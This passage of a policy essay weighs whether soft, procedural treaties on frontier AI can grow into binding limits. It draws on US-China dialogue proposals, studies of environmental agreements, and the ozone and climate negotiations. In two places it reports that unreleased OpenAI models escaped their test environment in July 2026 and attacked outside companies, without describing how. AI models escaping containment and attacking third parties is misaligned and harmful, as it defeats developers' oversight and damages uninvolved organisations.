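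De Búrca and colleagues themselves say that experimentalist governance tends to appear where governments cannot write comprehensive rules, where civil society is active, and where the issue involves no fundamental disagreement or "high politics". AI meets the first two conditions, but frontier models fail the third because the US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a matter of national power. The theory fits the testing of medical software or customer-service chatbots much better than it fits a cap on the largest training runs.

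The other problem is that AI changes faster than treaties do. A 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe and North America required little beyond monitoring and research at a time when states disagreed about acid rain. The findings helped to persuade governments, and a protocol to cut sulphur emissions followed six years later, which is quick for a treaty. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) estimates that AI models' capability as hacking tools doubles every four months, and says that the field does not allow "the luxury of extended diplomatic process". At that rate, capability would grow eightfold between annual conferences and about 260,000-fold in six years. The trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for that long, but even if growth were much slower, delegates at a yearly meeting would be reviewing models that developers had already replaced.

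States sometimes learn faster from events. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, the Trump administration moved within a few months in 2026 from hostility towards AI regulation to what was in effect a secret licensing system for frontier models, without any international process to persuade it. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked outside companies, and the Center wanted American officials to open talks with China with a briefing on the incident. A channel for sharing such evidence could change minds in weeks. For the learning argument to hold on a short timeline, most of the learning has to come from something like this, and only a little from the slow effects of annual conferences.

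### Rivals who will talk but will not stop

The argument from participation rests on what governments are willing to do now. A cap needs both the United States and China, and neither has been ready to accept one. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, argue that such talks should aim for a common understanding of AI and that negotiating specific outcomes should wait. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, argues that governments should begin modestly, by talking now, because the technology moves so fast and diplomatic breakthroughs are so hard to reach.

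In September 2026, the Center for American Progress made the fullest case for a US-China dialogue. It did not expect a treaty, and argued that the two governments need only self-interest, not mutual trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an uncontrolled American model that caused chaos in China could threaten its rule. The Center proposed an emergency line, a working group with a date for its next meeting, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement from the two presidents. It also wanted the two sides to define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require both to slow development. That definition would be the closest of these proposals to a limit, and probably the hardest to agree on.

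How far such talks could lead depends on why each government refuses a cap. If both would prefer mutual restraint to a race but fear being the only one to stop, information can change the outcome, because each side needs to learn only that the other would stop too and that it could verify this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause" is consistent with this explanation, and the Center for American Progress cautiously reads it that way. But if one side wants to win the race whatever the other does, talks will not produce a cap. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy cites an analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, according to which fear of falling further behind the United States drives China's AI priorities more than the danger of misuse by criminals or terrorists. If that is right, the two governments may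 not be negotiating about the same thing.

Talks may also suit everyone because they lead nowhere. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports discussions on crisis management and military AI because they would not constrain American developers. It then warns officials not to let the talks drift towards enforceable limits, pointing out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. This warning helps defenders of beginning with procedure a little, since it shows that an opponent of limits fears talks could lead to them. It also points to a problem for them, because participants who joined on the understanding that nothing would bind them have good reason to leave or obstruct the talks once someone proposes a binding limit.

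The more practical proposals run into this difficulty over scope. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow, and both sides see some value in attending. But the maritime agreement dates from 1998 and has not led to a limit on either navy. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group that starts with easy information sharing and could become one that "ratchets up" into deeper cooperation. It is hard to deepen a dialogue this way and also keep it going, because widening the agenda gives up the narrow scope that helps it last.

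Narrow talks have some value even if limits never follow. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to China to discuss the loss of control over AI with counterparts there, because they see a common cause in that danger. An emergency line might prevent an accident with an AI system from becoming a military crisis. That is a good reason to set one up, but it does not answer the objection that binding limits will come too late. Even narrow talks cannot be taken for granted. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that earlier dialogues failed, but thought that one between Trump and Xi might go differently.

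Participation therefore helps with a short timeline only if the major powers' refusal is conditional and the talks are designed to test whether it is. Defenders should also weigh participation against the concessions made to secure it. The wide exemptions in the Council of Europe convention have so far secured an American signature but no ratification.

### When the alternative is no agreement

The defenders' last argument is that a procedural treaty should usually be compared with what would exist without it, rather than with the strict treaty critics want. Villalobos and Maas think conferences and networks of national officials might slowly fill the gaps in a vague treaty with mechanisms that would not otherwise have existed. They also consider an outcome worse than a single weak treaty, in which the world splits between two. The United States and its allies might agree on light model safety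 rules that protect their lead, while China gathers poorer countries around a treaty on sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. A broad convention with vague duties might keep both groups in one system.

Strict agreements have been proposed, both in the MIRI draft and in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on clear prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December they had concluded no such agreement. Even procedure was hard to agree on. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

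One reply is that diplomats are too quick to call ambitious agreements impossible. Greminger (2026), in a speech for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, noted that states with fundamentally different world views had recently agreed on UN treaties on cybercrime and ocean conservation, and suggested that a shared sense of threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate. These treaties show that large negotiations can still succeed. But neither requires a great power to give up a technology it considers decisive, so they are better evidence that an AI reporting treaty is feasible than that a cap is.

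A short timeline does little to weaken this argument, since a reporting treaty cannot take the place of a cap that no major power would accept in time. The treaty might not do much good, but it would still be better than no agreement. The argument fails if a cap is obtainable, or if the treaty makes one harder to obtain later, for example by relieving public pressure, as Dimitrov describes.

The chances of agreeing a cap can change quickly, as the American turn towards licensing showed. After a serious accident, governments might accept within a month what they had refused for years. A procedural treaty would then be most useful if it had already given them chip registers, trained inspectors and working channels of communication. It would be least useful if its members felt obliged to take every proposal through a conference that needed everyone's consent.

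## Whether agreements that start soft grow stricter

Supporters of starting with procedure expect a weak treaty to grow stronger as its members work together, while critics expect it to stay weak. Governments went from vague duties to binding cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals within a few years, but the biodiversity convention has produced nothing comparable in more than thirty years. Since each side can pick cases like these to support its view, the few comparisons that cover many treaties are a better place to start.

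### A comparison of fifty environmental agreements

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) reported the most direct test of the transformational view, the idea that taking part in a treaty gradually leads states to want stricter rules. Downs and two colleagues examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and had been signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or provided only for non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases too vague to classify, such as "appropriate action". The other ten specified a sanction, a fine or some form of domestic enforcement.

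The researchers then scored each agreement for depth of cooperation by estimating how much members' behaviour had changed since the agreement began. Depth and enforcement were closely related, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A little over half of the variation in depth (0.74 squared, or 0.55) therefore goes along with variation in enforcement.

Downs explains the link through the temptation to cheat. A government that would save twenty million dollars by breaking an agreement needs a stronger threat of punishment to deter it than one that would save two million. No threat is needed where nobody gains by cheating, and Downs's examples include rules for emergencies at sea and procedures for notifying other states of nuclear accidents. Many duties in an AI agreement that begins with procedure are similar, although a government might want to hide an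 embarrassing accident. States could comply with such an agreement for years without showing whether they would comply with a cap on training compute, which some of them would profit from breaking.

To find out whether soft agreements deepen, Downs and colleagues identified the 14 that had fully followed the transformational approach. At signing, these agreements were designed for nearly universal membership, required little of members, needed near-unanimity for decisions, and handled non-compliance through negotiation. The researchers compared them with seven agreements that each began with fewer states and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later. The remaining 29 fitted neither pattern.

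The median agreement that started strict was 53 percent deeper than the median one that started soft, and nearly a third of those that started soft appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members. Other states still joined the seven strict agreements, whose membership grew by 308 percent on average, which would turn a founding group of six into about 24.

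Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom developed the criticism in a longer article in 2000, *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?* In the 1998 article, Downs argues that states change their minds, but usually because prices or technology have changed. For example, a ban on oil-based drilling fluids in the north-east Atlantic became much easier once companies had developed water-based ones. Governments outside a treaty also learn about dangers, through journalists and campaigners. Discussion often achieves nothing, as decades of talks over Cyprus and between the two Koreas had shown.

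Waiting for everyone can therefore hold back cooperation. Downs asks what would have happened if France and Germany had delayed European integration in the 1950s and brought Britain into a looser agreement that it found unthreatening. Integration would then have depended on how quickly British opinion changed. The six founders went ahead without Britain, which joined about two decades later.

### How much the comparison proves

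Downs asked readers to treat these data with "a healthy dose of skepticism", and the tiny samples justify it. Nearly a third of fourteen is about four agreements, so reclassifying one or two would noticeably change the result. One agreement could also greatly change the average growth in membership. If it grew from five members to fifty, an increase of 900 percent, it would add almost 130 percentage points to an average over seven agreements.

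Downs calls the depth scale crude, and it is hard to see how it could be otherwise. It compares behaviour before and after an agreement, so it credits the treaty with whatever else changed in the meantime. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a later study of the world trade system, distinguishes between the cooperation members promise and their actual cooperation. Measuring actual cooperation, as Downs did, avoids giving credit for empty promises. But it can't isolate the treaty's effect without a good estimate of what states would have done anyway.

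The sample probably makes strict agreements look better than they are, because it includes only treaties in force. An ambitious treaty that too few states ratified would be left out, while a soft treaty that everyone ratified and nobody acted on would count as a failure. A fair comparison would include the strict treaties that governments attempted but never completed.

Selection bias is the most serious concern. States may choose soft forms when they disagree and strict ones when they already want the same thing. If so, the fourteen soft agreements dealt with harder problems on average, and strict texts might have done no better on them. Downs reports controlling for the number of members but not for the difficulty of the problem. Matz-Lück's argument about stalemate has the same weakness, since disagreement produces both the vague convention and the slow protocol.

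The comparison therefore can't show that starting soft causes agreements to stay weak. But it gives good reason to doubt that soft agreements reliably grow stricter, which the strongest version of the supporters' case requires. It also weakens the claim that a demanding founding text will permanently deter other states. Supporters can answer that about two-thirds of the soft agreements achieved something, which is better than nothing if a strict agreement was never available.

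The finding is hard to apply to AI because, according to Downs, starting small works only if the founders gain a lot from cooperating among themselves. The states that banned landmines in 1997 gained a lot, since many had mines in their own soil, and they went ahead without Russia, China or India. By contrast, Downs writes that a group of developing states that agreed not to research missile defences would gain almost nothing. A cap on frontier training among states with no frontier developer looks more like the missile example. For AI, a strict founding group would have to include the United States and China, the two hardest states to recruit.

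### Whether more members mean weaker terms

The advice to start with few members rests on the idea that each reluctant member weakens the terms for everyone. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that this depends on the often unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy.

Suppose eleven states are ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, and a majority vote sets one required cut for all members. If all eleven join, the vote will settle on the cut preferred by the sixth state, because it is in the middle. If only the five most willing join, the vote will settle on the larger cut preferred by the third, so adding reluctant states weakens the rule. But if each state can have its own target, a reluctant state can accept a small cut without reducing anyone else's.

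Gilligan works through an example with five states. Without a treaty, four emit 1 unit of pollution each and the fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. A treaty that includes the fifth reduces it to about 2.2, even though the fifth state cuts only from 2 to 1.34. Its cut makes the agreement more valuable to the others, so the state that proposes the treaty can ask three of them to cut to 0.11 units each instead of 0.33.

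The model makes cooperation easier than it is in practice, because no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. No state can therefore stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. The result also does not directly support starting with procedure, because every treaty in the model contains substantive limits from the first day and the model concerns only who should join.

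Whether separate targets could work for AI depends on what the treaty limits. Governments could negotiate different national ceilings on the number of AI chips, much as they negotiate different emission targets. But a threshold meant to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable system would have to be the same everywhere, because a single training run above it could produce one. A partial emissions cut by a reluctant state still helps, since pollution adds up across countries, whereas a ban on an AI system may achieve very little if one country is free to build it. For the limits that critics care about most, separate targets therefore don't resolve the conflict between wide membership and strict terms.

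### Which treaties achieve their aims

There is more evidence on the basic question of whether treaties work at all. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarizes a 2022 review they published with colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled results from the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect.

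The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, showed any promise. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not linked to better results. This is a problem for supporters of beginning with procedure, since oversight and transparency make up most of what a procedural AI treaty would contain. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort and might do unintended harm.

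The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results in the review, including an increase in child labour. One tentative explanation is that repressive governments signed to win diplomatic approval and faced few consequences for breaking their promises. This is the closest the comparative evidence comes to Dimitrov's empty institutions, in which a signature relieves pressure for action. The match is loose, because the studies measured how governments treated children, not whether public pressure fell.

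The finding about enforcement is tentative, and Poirier and Hoffman call for more research on when such design features help. The trade system also fits the advice only partly. Among the studies of social and civil liberties outcomes, two of the largest intended effects, a reduction in child labour and easier migration to new member countries, were associated with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Yet for decades the losing side in a GATT dispute could veto the ruling.

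The review also leaves out treaties between two countries, including most of the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. It measures whether treaties achieved their aims, but the dispute about AI is partly over whether a weak treaty leads to a stronger one. A monitoring agreement might change nothing measurable in its first decade and still make a later cap possible.

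Studies found larger effects when they measured from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal process that follows. If so, an AI agreement might do some good within months, which matters if time is short. But early effects that don't build up contradict supporters' expectation that years of participation will make states more ambitious.

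Researchers disagree about how much such studies can show. The political scientist Oran Young, who has long argued that enforcement is of little use in international affairs, was cautiously optimistic that researchers could learn more about what makes environmental treaties effective, even with the limited methods available.

### How long particular agreements took

Individual histories show what the later treaties contained, which the averages do not. The interval in the table runs from the first text, or from the decision to begin talks where no text exists, to the date specific treaty duties took effect.

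| Subject | Starting point | Later treaty adopted | In force | Interval | What the later treaty requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1989 | 4 years | Cuts in production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals |
| European air pollution | Convention, 1979 | First sulphur protocol, 1985 | 1987 | 8 years | A 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions |
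| Biodiversity | Convention, 1992 (in force 1993) | Protocols, 2000 and 2010 | 2003 and 2014 | 11 and 22 years | Mostly consent and information procedures |
| Tobacco | Convention, 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade, 2012 | 2018 | 15 years | Licensing, tracking and penalties against smuggling |
| Trade in hazardous chemicals | Voluntary codes, late 1980s | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | 2004 | About 15 years | Consent of the importing country |
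| Autonomous weapons | Decision to hold UN talks, 2013 | None | None | 13 years so far | Undecided |

Only the ozone and air pollution agreements clearly moved from procedure to limits on the harm itself. The biodiversity protocols govern trade in genetically modified organisms and access to genetic resources, and a country can comply with both while still losing forest. The rules on hazardous chemicals became binding but remained procedural. Exporters first sought the importing country's consent voluntarily, and the 1998 treaty made this obligatory. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* cites the tobacco protocol as an example of how governments can add to a framework convention, but that protocol regulates smuggling and doesn't limit how much tobacco people may legally buy.

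In *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, Bodansky and Diringer (2010) read this kind of history more optimistically. They argue that international regimes seldom begin fully formed, and that they deepen as governments agree on the problem, learn which policies work and come to trust the institution. The European Court of Human Rights gained trust slowly. States agreed to create it in 1950 but took eight years to set it up, and by 1970 it had issued only nine judgments. It now issues over 1,500 decisions a year. The trade system began in 1947 as the GATT, with 23 members, no organization and no procedure for settling disputes. In 1995 the GATT became part of the World Trade Organization, whose rulings a losing government cannot veto.

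These agreements began soft and led to strict obligations, so they count against any claim that weak agreements always stay weak, but the change took decades. Bodansky and Diringer write that there is "nothing inevitable" about such growth and that regimes sometimes move backwards. They recommend gradual development for climate policy because they saw no faster route that governments would accept, and they do not claim it is best.

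A UN General Assembly resolution against driftnet fishing greatly reduced the practice on the high seas, although it was not legally binding and no treaty followed. Governments adopted this limit without first building a reporting system, which complicates the assumption that limits have to come last. The case suggests that governments can sometimes reach an outcome sooner by making a limit non-binding than by weakening it. It may not carry over to AI, though, because fishing fleets are visible from the air and driftnets never gave any government a decisive military advantage.

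European air pollution is the best case for beginning with monitoring and research, but its first protocol was less impressive than the date suggests. The United States, Britain and Poland, all large emitters, stayed out, and several states that joined were already on course to meet the target for other reasons. Later protocols on other pollutants made the agreement stricter, and in 1999, two decades after the first convention, governments combined several of these into one comprehensive set of limits.

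The talks on autonomous weapons come closest to the AI dispute in subject matter and in the states involved. In 2013, governments decided to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They held the talks under a UN convention on conventional weapons, which works by consensus. After meetings of experts, they endorsed guiding principles in 2019. *The Science Diplomat* reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that on 21 November they agreed to begin developing rules. Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

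Thirteen years of talks thus produced a decision to start drafting. Supporters can fairly say that the subject was unusually hard because the leading armies want these weapons. Members of the same UN convention moved much faster on lasers designed to blind soldiers, adopting a protocol in 1995 that banned them before any army had used them widely. They worked under the same consensus rule in both cases, but the major powers had less to give up on lasers.

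The intervals in the table depend on where one starts counting, so they don't reliably show which agreements moved fastest. The UN's environment programme adopted a plan for research on the ozone layer in 1977, and formal negotiations began in 1982. Ozone took twelve years if one counts from 1977, which is the starting point that matches the autonomous weapons row. Much of the work that made the Montreal Protocol possible was done before there was any treaty to build on.

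### Why the ozone agreement moved quickly, and whether AI is similar

The ozone agreements remain the best evidence that a convention with almost no specific duties can lead promptly to strict ones. The 1987 protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. By 1990 governments had agreed to eliminate them. Five conditions helped: a small number of producers, the prospect of substitutes, American leadership, trade restrictions on countries that stayed out, and damage that people could see. Of these, only the small number of producers clearly applies to AI at present.

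Gilligan notes that when the Montreal Protocol took effect, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption. A handful of chemical companies made most of the supply. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. A few companies in the United States and China train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips from very few manufacturers. Negotiators would need to bind far fewer producers than in most environmental treaties.

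But the number of potential AI producers is likely to grow while governments negotiate. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling, whereas CFC factories did not become many times cheaper each year. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it and train it further. The Americans and the Europeans, the two groups that mattered most for ozone, were also allies, so having only two main parties favored agreement more than it does between rivals.

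Substitutes changed what the chemical industry wanted. Downs explains American support for the protocol partly by the success of DuPont and Allied Signal in developing alternatives to CFCs, after which both companies had reason to lobby for international limits. They stood to sell the replacements in every country that phased out the old products. (Some of the most important ones reached the market only after 1987, so the expectation of substitutes mattered as well as their existence.)

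AI developers have no comparable product to switch to. A company barred from building a more capable general model can sell specialized tools or find new uses for its existing models, but its investors have paid for much more than that. No method yet makes highly capable systems reliably controllable, but one that did might serve as a substitute, since the first company to own it could profit from a rule that required it.

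Downs gives another example of technology changing what states would accept, which may suit AI better. Reconnaissance satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's weapons without controversial inspections on the ground, which helped arms control develop. Cheap and discreet ways to check what a data centre is doing could have a similar effect. They would reduce the fear that a rival is cheating, though they wouldn't reduce the profit from building stronger models in the way that substitutes reduced the profit from CFCs.

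The United States led on ozone partly because it had already acted at home. It banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and American companies that expected more domestic rules wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. On AI, President Trump has rejected international governance, so the condition of American leadership is not met for now. But the licensing system his administration built up during 2026 might eventually create the same incentive. American developers that need a licence to release a model would have a commercial reason to want Chinese developers to need one too. A treaty reached this way would result mainly from domestic law, and an international reporting agreement would play only a small part.

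The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals between its members and countries that stayed outside. That gave countries a reason to join and discouraged companies from moving production to a non-member. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could threaten non-members with similar restrictions, and this would probably work on most countries. It would be much less effective against China, which makes its own chips, though fewer and less efficient ones. Nobody could use it against the United States, where the leading chip designers are based. The United States could offer to relax its existing controls on advanced chip exports to China in exchange for an agreement, but for now those controls are a source of grievance between the two governments whose cooperation matters most.

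Evidence of visible damage emerged at a helpful time for the ozone negotiators. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Satellite images of the "hole" soon became familiar, and voters could easily understand the threat of skin cancer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, but they were responding to a measured loss of ozone.

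AI has begun to produce incidents of its own, such as the escape of unreleased OpenAI models from a test environment in July 2026. Such an incident shows that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, but not that a future system would cause a global catastrophe. People who already disagree about that risk can interpret the same incident differently. Ozone loss was gradual and, over many decades, reversible, so governments could see the damage and still act in time. With AI, a harm large enough to convince everyone might come too late for a limit to prevent the worst outcome. A smaller accident that frightened governments without doing lasting damage would be more useful, but nobody can count on one happening.

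CFCs were also easier to limit because, although they were useful industrial chemicals, no government thought that its security or its rank among the powers depended on them. The subject was largely free of the "high politics" that de Búrca and colleagues regard as an obstacle. The contrast between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons supports the same conclusion. Domestic politics or a serious accident could lead the American government to support limits fairly quickly. A larger change would be needed for both Washington and Beijing to stop regarding the most capable AI as a source of national power, and no precedent in the table shows a procedural agreement causing such a change.

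## What the climate negotiations show

The climate negotiations are critics' usual example of procedure that never led to limits. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and have held a conference almost every year since 1995, while global emissions have grown by more than half since 1990. But most developed countries did accept binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, though the popular version of this history leaves that out.

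### From Rio to Paris

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 and entered into force in 1994, obliges its parties to count their emissions, draw up national programmes and report on both. Developed countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. American negotiators refused to make this a binding target, so the convention began as an almost purely procedural treaty.

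The parties soon moved toward binding limits. At their first conference, in 1995, they concluded that the existing commitments were inadequate and opened talks on a protocol, which they adopted in Kyoto in December 1997. The protocol set legally binding caps on most developed countries' emissions for 2008 to 2012, which together came to about 5 percent below their 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no caps, on the principle that the countries most responsible for the problem should act first.

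The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. In July 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that capped American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. The protocol could enter into force only if the countries ratifying it included developed countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and Russia for about 17, so if neither ratified, the others could reach only 47 percent. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, thirteen years after governments adopted the UN climate convention.

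*Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports full legal compliance with Kyoto's caps. Compliance was easier than that suggests because emissions in Russia and Ukraine had already collapsed along with Soviet industry, other countries could buy credits abroad, and Canada, which was heading far above its cap, withdrew before the first period ended. A second round of caps, which did not include Japan or Russia, covered 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the round ended.

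Governments had hoped to agree on a successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen in December 2009, this time with commitments from the large developing economies. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political accord in the final hours, but a handful of other countries objected, and the conference took note of the accord without adopting it. The accord invited countries to name their own targets, an approach that became the basis of the Paris Agreement of December 2015. Paris entered into force in under a year, whereas Kyoto had taken more than seven.

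The climate talks therefore moved from procedure to binding limits in five years and later moved most of the way back. The parties went beyond their first commitments almost at once, which doesn't fit the critics' view that a minimal first agreement becomes the most that parties will accept. But years of taking part did not persuade the United States to accept a cap, and governments eventually gave up on negotiated caps altogether, which doesn't fit the supporters' view either. Kyoto also shows a risk of putting limits first, since a binding cap that left out the largest emitter, and soon afterwards the fastest-growing one, could not stop global emissions from rising.

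### What the Paris Agreement makes binding

The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, but most of its firm duties are procedural.

| Step | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| Making a pledge | Submit a national pledge to limit emissions, and a new one every five years |
| Choosing its size | Decide for itself, although each pledge is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition" |
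| Carrying it out | Pursue domestic measures with the aim of meeting the pledge, with no duty to meet it |
| Reporting | Report its emissions and progress regularly, and let experts review the reports |
| Falling short | Answer to a committee that can advise but cannot punish |

American law strongly influenced this wording. A binding emissions target would probably have needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which President Obama could not get. Hours before the conference adopted the agreement by consensus, the American delegation noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets. The delegation insisted on "should", and the organisers treated the change as correcting a typing error.

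A country can meet all these procedural duties and change very little. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which estimates the warming implied by governments' policies, even has a rule for countries whose pledges are weaker than what their existing policies would deliver. Many governments also neglect the duties themselves. Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming says UN* (2025) reported that only about a third of countries had announced the required 2035 target by the end of September 2025. A year later about two-thirds had submitted new pledges.

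In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, concluded in an advisory opinion that states do not have full discretion over the content of their pledges. Each state must use due diligence to make its pledge as ambitious as it can, and the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* summarises the opinion as making 1.5°C the agreement's central target for all countries. Climate Analytics (2025), one of the research institutes behind the tracker, describes the 1.5°C limit itself as a legal obligation. That reading goes further than the opinion, because the court described a duty to make a serious effort, which a state does not break merely because warming exceeds 1.5°C. Advisory opinions are also not binding, though judges and litigants can rely on them.

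The opinion shows that a procedural duty can gain some substance without a new protocol. Wiersema attributes a similar "thickening" to conferences of the parties, but here a court did it, ten years after governments adopted the text. The court could do so because the Paris Agreement contains a temperature goal against which judges could measure the pledges. An AI convention that only required reports would give a court much less basis for doing the same than one that also stated an outcome, such as keeping developers in control of their systems.

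### Emissions since 1990

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges with the cuts that the Paris goals require. Its October 2026 report put greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Those rates imply about 35 billion tonnes in 1990, and the UN's climate science panel has estimated 38 billion, so emissions have risen by between a half and two-thirds since then.

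The UNEP summary, reposted as Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares the pledges with two pathways. All the cuts in the table are relative to 2025.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut if every country fully carries out its new pledge | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cut needed to keep warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Cut needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible | 18% | 45% |

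Even if governments fully deliver their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C pathway and 16 billion above the 1.5°C pathway. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) puts warming by 2100 at 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

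UNEP also concluded that the chance to hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot "has been lost". Critics of beginning with procedure can cite this finding. Governments wrote the 1.5°C goal into a treaty in 2015, then met every year, submitted pledges and reviewed each other's reports. Within eleven years, the goal in its original sense was out of reach. Delay also made the remaining task harder. A pathway that began in 2019 required emissions cuts of 5.0 percent a year until 2030, while the new pathway requires 5.7 percent a year until 2035 and still allows more warming.

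### The treaty's form and the interests behind it

These figures show that the negotiations have not done enough, but not that their procedural form is to blame. Stoddard and colleagues tried to explain why three decades of effort had failed to bring emissions down. They note that people released more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the previous 240 years (804 billion). The 23 researchers reviewed the literature through nine subjects, including economics, energy systems, inequality and lifestyles, and the design of international agreements was only part of one of them.

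Stoddard and colleagues take several complaints about the treaty's form seriously. Governments never agreed on voting rules, so the conference decides by consensus, which tends to produce weak outcomes and gives small groups of countries great leverage. Rich countries have repeatedly provided less money than they promised. Another complaint is that the fixed division between developed and developing countries let emerging economies delay making commitments. Stoddard and colleagues reply that the convention contained ways to reclassify a country, so they attribute the rigidity to politics. They call the Paris Agreement a "clear weakening" of developed countries' commitments compared with Kyoto, but found that neither approach had done enough by 2021 to change the course of global emissions.

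The review concludes that criticisms of the design have "some explanatory value", but that deliberate political strategy, unequal power and a lack of leadership appear to matter more. It judges that the United States has done more than any other nation to undermine action. Fossil fuel companies and allied think tanks spread doubt about the science from at least 1989. Later, companies lobbied against climate policies while professing support for the Paris Agreement. Exporting countries such as Saudi Arabia stalled the negotiations, and the review attributes the agreement's omission of fossil fuels to lobbying.

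Stoddard and colleagues base this judgement on a wide review of existing research, and they don't measure how much each cause contributed. They also gave priority to contributors willing to challenge orthodox views, which may have made power more prominent in their answer. The effects of the negotiations' form are also hard to separate from those of the parties' interests. An oil exporter could stall the conference because decisions required consensus, which made its opposition much more effective than it would have been under majority voting.

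Even so, the review counts against the claim that states gave up achievable limits by starting with procedure. The United States refused a binding target in 1992 and again after Kyoto, and it would have refused a stricter first text too. The review also largely contradicts Dimitrov's idea that empty institutions relieve public pressure. Stoddard and colleagues credit the negotiations with mobilising civil society and with setting off waves of national climate laws after Kyoto entered into force, after Copenhagen and after Paris. But companies that endorsed Paris while lobbying against the policies it called for were using the agreement as cover, much as Dimitrov would expect.

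### How much credit Paris deserves

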